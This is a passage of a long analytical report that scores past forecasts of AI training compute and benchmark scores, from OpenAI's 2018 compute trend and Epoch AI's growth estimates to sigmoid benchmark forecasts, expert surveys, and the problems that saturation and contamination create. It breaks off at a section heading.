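Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, according to OpenAI's figures. The table extends the trend from AlphaGo Zero's release in October 2017 and compares the extrapolation with Epoch AI's estimates for four later models, each the largest known at its release.

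| Model | Release | Trend (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 270 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 45,000 |

The trend predicted nine doublings of training compute between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but there was only about one. GPT-3 kept the record until August 2021, when the trend line was more than 13 doublings above AlphaGo Zero. Using OpenAI's rounder figure of 10x a year would only reduce the overestimate for GPT-3 to a factor of about 180.

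The size of the slowdown depends on which version of the data is used. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's figure, and its dataset doesn't include a reason for the difference. With Epoch's figure, the model with the most training compute at the end of 2017 was Google's translation system GNMT, released in September 2016 with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as GNMT, which is more than five doublings, compared with one under OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

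The 2018 trend still fails on these figures. Extended from GNMT, it predicts about 170 times the compute used to train GPT-3. But the slowdown starts earlier. The record for training compute grew 11x a year from AlexNet to GNMT, almost exactly OpenAI's rate, then rose by only a third over the next three years. If the newer estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, growth had already stalled when OpenAI published its trend.

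### What critics said at the time

OpenAI's own account of the field's history gave reasons to expect a break in the trend. Before 2012, training compute had doubled only about every two years. From 2012 to 2014, most large projects used one to eight GPUs (graphics chips, which suit AI training). From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and after that new algorithms and specialised chips let researchers spread training over many more. Part of the growth therefore came from a one-time catch-up, as researchers began using hardware they could already have bought.

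Carey (2018) warned within weeks that experiments growing at this rate, 11.5x a year, would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI had estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if the hardware cost $5 million in 2018 and chips delivered 1.35x more computation per dollar each year, a rate that Epoch AI later estimated, spending would have to grow 8.5x a year to sustain the trend. A single training run would then need $1 trillion of hardware in less than six years.

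In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), Garfinkel objected to reading the trend as a sign that much more capable systems would arrive soon. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each advance had taken more compute than they thought, so they had overestimated the returns to compute. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last. He expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something else changed.

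Carey and Garfinkel were right that the growth could not last, but it slowed long before it reached the limit they had in mind. On the assumptions above, staying on the trend until May 2020 would have required about $360 million of hardware, which the largest technology companies could have afforded. Such calculations give the latest date by which a trend must break, but it can break much earlier.

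### Epoch AI's slower trend

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, published in 2022, used a broader sample of milestone systems, chosen for influence, citations or advances on earlier results. Training compute grew 4.4x a year (95% interval 3.8x to 5.3x) across 98 models released from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 models, found growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, and concluded that the trend had held.

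The estimates of 4.4x and 4.1x a year cover the same twelve years, so most of their agreement is not evidence of forecasting accuracy. That can be tested only on models released after the first study. For these models, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

The central estimate matches the old rate exactly, but the interval is so wide that very different forecasts would also have passed. It includes both Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months (1.6x a year), and the 11.5x a year of OpenAI's failed trend. Over the 27 months covered, the ends of the interval correspond to total growth of 2.5x and about 260x.

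The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. If growth had fallen from 4x to 2x a year in February 2022, a test at the 5% level would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the change, even if the old rate were known exactly. The interval is wide because notable models range from small research projects to the largest commercial systems, and their compute typically differs from the trend by a factor of about 60.

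The 2022 study also estimated that training compute for the largest models alone grew 2.3x a year from 2016 to 2022 (95% interval: 1.6x to 3.0x). A forecaster interested in the frontier would naturally have chosen this rate, but it gave much worse forecasts. The next table starts from FLAN 137B, which used 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is the largest model in today's data that was out by February 2022.

| Growth rate from the 2022 study | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
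|---|---|---|
| 4.4x a year (all notable models) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.3x a year (largest models) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the outcome | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The 4.4x growth rate for all notable models predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4 almost exactly. The rate for the largest models gave forecasts that were too low, by a factor of 3 for GPT-4 and 10 for Grok 4. The accuracy of the 4.4x forecasts is partly luck, because starting from the second-largest model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, would make them about three times lower.

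Epoch AI has since changed its definition of the frontier. In the 2022 study, frontier models were those unusually large for their time, while in the 2024 study they were those in the top ten for compute at their release. On the 2024 data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010 and the new one gives 5.3x. Part of any difference between the two studies' estimates of frontier growth therefore comes from the change in definition.

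### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The 2024 study also includes a backtest of frontier training compute. It starts from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projects growth of 4x and 5x a year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The projections come close to the compute used for each model. But Epoch AI estimated those growth rates from data up to May 2024, which include both models, so the backtest is closer to an in-sample fit than to a forecast.

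Epoch AI also gives the rates for models released before GPT-3 or in the weeks around it. Growth from 2010 to June 2020 was 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. The calculation for GPT-4, which came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, is

- low: 3 × 10²³ × 3.2^2.8 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- high: 3 × 10²³ × 6.9^2.8 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table compares these rates with the ones in the headline backtest.

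| Growth rate | Data used to estimate it | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | Up to May 2024 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x a year | Up to May 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2x a year | Up to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x a year | Up to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimated outcome | | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Removing the later data widens the range of forecasts for GPT-4 from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 8. The outcome falls near the middle of the wider range, so Epoch AI is right that the earlier rates were reasonably consistent with it. But the frontier rate, which was the natural choice for forecasting the largest model, gave forecasts that were too high by a factor of 3 for GPT-4 and 5 for Gemini Ultra.

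Even this version gives the forecaster some hindsight, because Epoch AI was founded in 2021 and its rates weren't available in June 2020. OpenAI's trend was available then, and extending it from GPT-3 gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, which is 13 times too high.

The outcome is also uncertain, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 either way. If that range applied in full to training compute, any growth rate from 1.3x to 16x a year would be consistent with the result. The range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed, that comes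 to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate is probably close if the leak is accurate.

Grok 4 is a fairer test of the 4–5x annual growth rates because it appeared a year after Epoch AI published them. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at those rates gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast succeeded, but for only one model and little more than a year ahead.

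### Did frontier growth break around 2018?

To check for breaks in the trend, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the frontier models in its 2024 data. It compared the curves by BIC, which penalises extra parameters, and by mean squared error in 10-fold cross-validation; lower is better for both. It then repeated the comparison without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which it considered unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games.

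| Curve | BIC relative to the single exponential | 10-fold error | Recent growth per year | BIC, without the AlphaGo models | 10-fold error, without | Recent growth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3x | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| Change of slope | −38 | 0.63 | 3.3x | −21 | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| Change of slope and level | −44 | 0.60 | 4.4x | −19 | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic (ever-faster growth) | +37 | 1.02 | – | +39 | 0.76 | – |

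BIC favours a break in 2018 with or without the two models. Epoch AI also refitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and both broken trends beat the single exponential every time. Epoch AI calls this result strong evidence of a slowdown.

The cross-validation results are much weaker. With all the models included, a change of slope reduces the mean squared error by 15%. Without the AlphaGo models, the reduction is only 4%, and the curve with a jump does slightly worse than the single exponential. The two AlphaGo data points therefore account for most of the apparent gain in accuracy. Their estimates are also the two that have since changed, and neither model would stand out from other large models of 2017 at the values in Epoch AI's current dataset.

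The study doesn't report whether the ten folds were random or contiguous blocks of time. Either way, most held-out models were predicted using curves fitted partly to later models, so the 10-fold error doesn't show which curve would have forecast best.

The choice matters for long forecasts because the recent growth rates of the four broken fits run from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, and over five years their forecasts differ by a factor of six. The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is too close to the forecasts from both slow and fast growth to show which rate is right. Starting from Gemini Ultra, growth of 3.3x a year gives 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and growth of 5.3x gives 7 × 10²⁶, both within about 50% of that estimate.

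Breaks were harder to find in other samples. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a change of slope and level improved BIC by 34 points but raised the 10-fold cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, so Epoch AI kept the single exponential. Among all notable models, no fit with a break was reliably better than the single exponential. When Epoch AI allowed a change of slope anyway, the 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. In some resamples, the best break date was late 2023, which left only a few months of data to determine the new slope.

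Training compute for the ten largest language models at any time shows a clearer break. A single exponential gives growth of 10x a year from 2017 to 2024, but a curve with a change of slope in mid-2020 fits better and gives 5x a year afterwards. Epoch AI attributes the break to language models starting small and growing quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Its dashboard still reports the rate of 5x a year since 2020, so the reported trend starts at about the date of a break that analysts found afterwards. The 90% interval of 4x to 6x describes growth within that period and does not allow for another break.

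### GPT-5 and the largest models

OpenAI's GPT models suggested a trend in which each whole-numbered generation uses roughly 100 times the training compute of the last. The publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP if the trend had held. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, the trend overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of about five or more.

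Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to new methods of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on a large body of text (pre-training). Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data while its competitors were releasing better models.

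Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, leaving too few for experiments and serving customers.

Whether this was a break depends on what the trend measures. Compute for the largest runs kept growing at roughly 5x a year through Grok 3 and Grok 4. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted the size of the largest run well but greatly overestimated the compute behind the best model. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute spent on a larger model that the developer used to generate its training data.

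Epoch AI expected training compute to resume its earlier growth, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute. After that, developers could no longer multiply post-training compute cheaply. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody can check the prediction without a public figure for the model's training compute.

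### Proposed limits on future growth

Two proposed limits would each cause a change of slope. The first concerns the length of training runs, which Epoch AI found had grown 1.4x a year since 2020 in a sample of 38 frontier language models. A developer gains compute by training for longer, but must start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L that must end on a given date is proportional to

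L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year. That gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Training compute could keep growing after that if developers used more chips, but longer runs would no longer add to its growth. Dividing the 5x annual growth by the 1.4x from longer runs leaves 3.6x a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, and removing that third on a logarithmic scale would leave 2.9x a year.

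The second limit is lead time. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors would also want to see returns at one scale before paying for the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2x a year in 2025, a rate that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year.

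This slowdown would affect a company's total compute first. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies devoted more of their chips to them. Spending has not slowed so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x.

Chip supply is another reason to doubt that training compute can keep growing 5x a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. With run length growing 1.4x a year, training compute can grow 5x only if the computing power of the chips used in the largest run grows 3.6x. That is faster than sales are growing, so the largest run would need a larger share of the world's supply each year.

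### Scoring a trend when the outcomes are missing

Checking whether these limits have taken effect requires compute figures for recent models, and most are missing. Costa's audit found no public compute figures for the closed 2026 models in its sample. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest run by then would have used 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five to nine times the known record. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute, and the published data would be the same in both cases. The known record is only a lower bound on the largest run, and it implies growth of at least 2.3x a year since Gemini Ultra. A lower bound can show that a forecast was too low, but it can't show that a forecast was too high, which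 is the error a trend extrapolation makes when growth slows.

Analysts can estimate the missing compute values, but the estimates may rest on the relationships the forecaster wants to test. Epoch AI infers the training compute of some closed models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. If a new method raises scores without much extra compute, as reasoning training did, the inferred compute will be too high unless the comparison models benefit from the same method.

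Training compute can also be estimated from the chips that a company is thought to have. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a rough calculation which suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos may have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would keep growth since Gemini Ultra at nearly 4x a year. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic used the chips for a three-month run at 40% of their peak speed, so it mainly shows what was possible. It also conflicts with what You had told Transformer, which was that he expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. No published figure shows which view is right.

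The same problem affects Epoch AI's extrapolation that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its model-by-model data, which end in September 2025, contain three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. If the count is still far below 30 by then, the forecaster will have to work out how many of the missing models were never built and how many have no public compute estimate.

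## Benchmark scores and how well they have been predicted

Developers publish benchmark scores even for models whose training compute they keep secret, so forecasts of scores are easier to check than forecasts of compute. Since scores can't exceed 100%, the usual trend model is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when the score reaches half the ceiling) and k is the steepness. Training compute can take the place of the date t. If the forecaster knows the ceiling, the curve becomes a straight line after a change of scale:

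ln[score / (L − score)] = k(t − m)

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

When a logistic curve with ceiling L, midpoint m and growth rate k is far below its ceiling, the score at time t is almost exactly L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). Data from this early part of the curve therefore determine k and the product L × e^(−km), but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 0.69/k years later hardly changes the early part of the curve.

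The table compares two invented curves. Curve A has a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 5.4 years and k = 1. Curve B has a ceiling of 50%, a midpoint of 4.37 years and k = 1.15.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 40.1% | 33.7% |
| 6 | 64.6% | 43.3% |
| 8 | 93.1% | 49.2% |

The curves stay within half a point of each other until year 4. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a score of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone, so a forecaster could not use yearly scores to tell the curves apart. In year 6 the gap is 21 points. The ceiling becomes visible only once the curve starts to bend, when much of the rise is already over.

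Forecasters often avoid the problem by fixing the ceiling in advance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), whose forecasts are scored below, set it at 100% for every benchmark but one. Fixing the ceiling makes the fit more stable, but if Curve B were correct, a forecaster who assumed 100% would predict 65% for year 6, and the actual score would be 43%.

### Owen's backtest on training compute

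Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a study by David Owen, was an early backtest of sigmoid forecasts. It used 36 models of 11 designs, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. The benchmarks were MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The method had three steps:

1. Estimate each model's loss (its error at predicting text) from its size and the amount of training data, and convert it into the compute that an ideally balanced model would need for the same loss.
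2. Fit a sigmoid from this scaled compute to the benchmark scores of the smaller models.
3. Predict the scores of the larger models, which played no part in the fit.

For predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead, the mean absolute error on aggregate scores was 6 percentage points, and it was larger for predictions further ahead. If compute grows 4x to 5x a year, one order of magnitude takes about a year and a half. But the test held out models by compute, not by date, so it didn't show whether the same curve would fit models trained with later methods.

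Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. The prediction error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Some abilities also appeared suddenly as models grew, and these rises were hard to predict from the low scores that preceded them.

Averaging many tasks helps because their separate errors partly cancel. Suppose each of 25 tasks has an independent error of 15 points, and all of them share a further error of 4 points. The typical error is then √(4² + 15²) = 15.5 points on one task and √(4² + 15²/25) = 5 points on the average of all 25. Averaging reduces the contribution of the independent errors from 15 points to 3, but the shared error stays at 4.

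Much of the variation in models' benchmark scores is shared across benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto examined 77 models on eight benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One weighted average of the scores (the first principal component, or PC-1) accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. If a new training method raises scores on most tasks, a forecast of this average will miss the change, as will forecasts of individual tasks.

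### Six methods compared

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether predicting a model's general ability first gives better forecasts of its benchmark scores. They forecast from either training compute or release date. One method predicted the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid. The other used a straight line to predict general ability, then a sigmoid to predict the score from that. They measured general ability with either PC-1 or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

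The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The researchers divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They used an expanding window with three splits, predicting each group after the first from all the earlier ones.

The first test measured how well each quantity predicts scores once its value is known. The RMSE was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The test used the held-out models' actual PC-1 and Elo values, which nobody has before a model exists, so the RMSEs for those two quantities are not errors of true forecasts.

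The table gives the RMSE of the six complete methods, which had to predict those values too. This test counted only frontier models.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor across all models but the better starting point for both two-step forecasts of the frontier. This is probably because small, weak models come out all the time, so the date is a poor guide to an average model's score, while at the frontier it reflects both growth in compute and improvements in training methods.

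The ranking is uncertain because there were few frontier models to score. Some test windows also covered only two months, as Pimpale and colleagues point out, so the backtest provides little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. The researchers predicted Elo ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models.

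An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a related benchmark, reports differences of 4% to 25% between two scaffolds running the same GPT model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. For low elicitation, they ran every model with the same simple scaffold. For high elicitation, they added the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and about 62% with high elicitation.

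The next table compares the forecasts with the closest available outcomes. Most of these outcomes are the best results at the end of 2025, as listed in Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey from that year.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
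| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No comparable result | – |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The low-elicitation outcome for SWE-bench Verified is Claude Opus 4.5's score on a leaderboard for which the SWE-bench team runs every model with the same minimal agent. The programmer Simon Willison reported the score in February 2026. The model ran with a high reasoning setting, whereas the forecast assumed no extra computation for answering, so the comparison is inexact. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, and its elicitation may also have differed from what the forecast assumed.

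The high-elicitation forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, compared with an RMSE of 9.5 points for the same method in the backtest. That is reasonable, given that the benchmarks were different and the horizon was longer. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified did much worse. It implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the actual gap was about 4.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, since almost all their data came from earlier models. Reasoning also plausibly explains the smaller gap, because a model that plans and checks its own work needs less help from a scaffold. The break therefore affected the benchmark's two forecasts very differently.

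Their forecasts of when scores would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. They gave March 2026 for high elicitation, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and January 2028 for low elicitation. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a minimal agent. The high-elicitation interval contained the outcome, but the low-elicitation date was at least 16 months too late.

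### Testing whether the curve itself moves

Owen's test held out models with more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the relationship between compute and scores stays the same over time. The researchers used thousands of models that developers had adapted from base models with known training compute. Models adapted from the same base can have very different scores, so they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed.

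They fitted a sigmoid to this boundary using an uneven penalty called pinball loss. A model r points above the curve adds 0.98r to the loss, and one r points below adds only 0.02r. Minimizing the total pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models remain above it.

They divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, then each of the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's fell at or below it. The check covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it tested drift over time and not extrapolation to larger models.

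This share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (a difficult part of BIG-Bench), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems), where too many new models exceeded the boundary fitted to the first period. It moved less on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

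An error of two points can mean that 4% of new models exceed the boundary instead of the intended 2%. If the boundary is too high, the error can't be more than two points, however far off the boundary is, because at most 100% of models can be at or below it. Averaged over all six benchmarks and measured within bands of similar compute, the error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute.

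Each test also looked only one quarter ahead. For a longer check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of compute. This check can detect a boundary that is too low but not one that is too high.

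In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. Part of the rise may come from extra compute, because developers now often train models of a given size on more data. But the boundary for mathematics also rose at equal compute, so a forecaster who knew future training compute exactly would still have underestimated the mathematics scores.

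### Human forecasters on the same benchmarks

People can consider news that a fitted curve leaves out. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
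|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced while the survey was open. The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests the Cybench forecasts were low because some forecasters judged the benchmark by how hard it seemed instead of extending its trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

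The survey's forecasts were similar to Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecasts, at 88% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% and 66% for Cybench. On each benchmark, both missed in the same direction. The survey was much closer to the actual result on RE-Bench, but its respondents were predicting the best score, while Pimpale and colleagues were predicting the score under low elicitation. The comparison doesn't show that human judgment did better than the trend model.

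Forecasts for FrontierMath changed after o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3's announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was around 10% above. The overall median was accurate partly because it combined these two groups of forecasts, whose errors went in opposite directions.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. Respondents were therefore well calibrated on average, but they were all predicting the same five outcomes in the same year, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate forecasts would be.

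Some forecasts were too high. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Other groups' forecasts have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a changing set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

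A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 95% interval for its underlying success rate therefore runs from about 15% to 58%, which makes the score weak evidence about ability. However, the experts were forecasting the best published score, and their forecast was clearly too low.

In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

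### When the outcome changes or disappears

A forecast can become impossible to score fairly if the benchmark saturates, models have seen its questions, or its maintainers change it. SWE-bench Verified has saturated, and Vals AI has archived it. The top three models in Vals AI's September 2026 ranking scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so the first and third are four problems apart. A forecast for 2028 could still be marked as too low, but the score would no longer measure how much models had improved. Owen's benchmark has a harder successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), and a curve fitted to the old scores doesn't apply to the new ones.

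The scores near 97% are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey cited analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. If nobody could pass those questions, the highest possible score would be 90% to 95%. Since models scored higher, either many of those questions were still solvable, or models produced the particular answers that the faulty tests accept. The questions come from public projects, so models may have seen the original fixes in training.

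Contamination, in which a model has learned from test questions or their answers, raises scores without a matching rise in ability. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Benchmaxx, a small model that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best models with the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not establish the cause of its high scores, but such outliers are one reason they fitted the 98% boundary instead of the highest score.

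They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. If models had trained on its questions, those released after the competition should score higher on it than their results on an older benchmark, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible.

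Corrections to a benchmark can change how accurate a forecast turns out to be, even after the forecast's date has passed. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and 40% of those in the fourth. In its capability index, Epoch now rescales scores from the original version to allow for these errors, and uses only the score from the corrected version, v2, for models tested on both.

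If no model can get credit for a faulty problem, the ceiling for the first three tiers was 57%, not 100%. The best model's 40.7% in the survey would then mean it solved about 71% of the sound problems. The median forecast of 40% was close to the published score but would be far too low for the rescaled one. The reviewer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast and later counted it as a mistake, but it is close to the rescaled score. When the best score was 24%, a forecaster could hardly have told from the scores alone which ceiling was right, as with Curves A and B.

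Smaller changes to a benchmark can also affect its scores. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after the survey, so its outcome comes partly from a different test. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on 477 of the 500 problems, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses 484. A score of 75% on 477 problems could be anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

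Forecasters can prevent some disputes by specifying the benchmark version, the set of problems, the scaffold and the source of the result in advance. They can also keep a benchmark going themselves, but this takes work. After the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, Zhang and colleagues had to run the benchmarks themselves to test their boundaries on later models.

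## Capability indices and time horizons across the arrival of reasoning models

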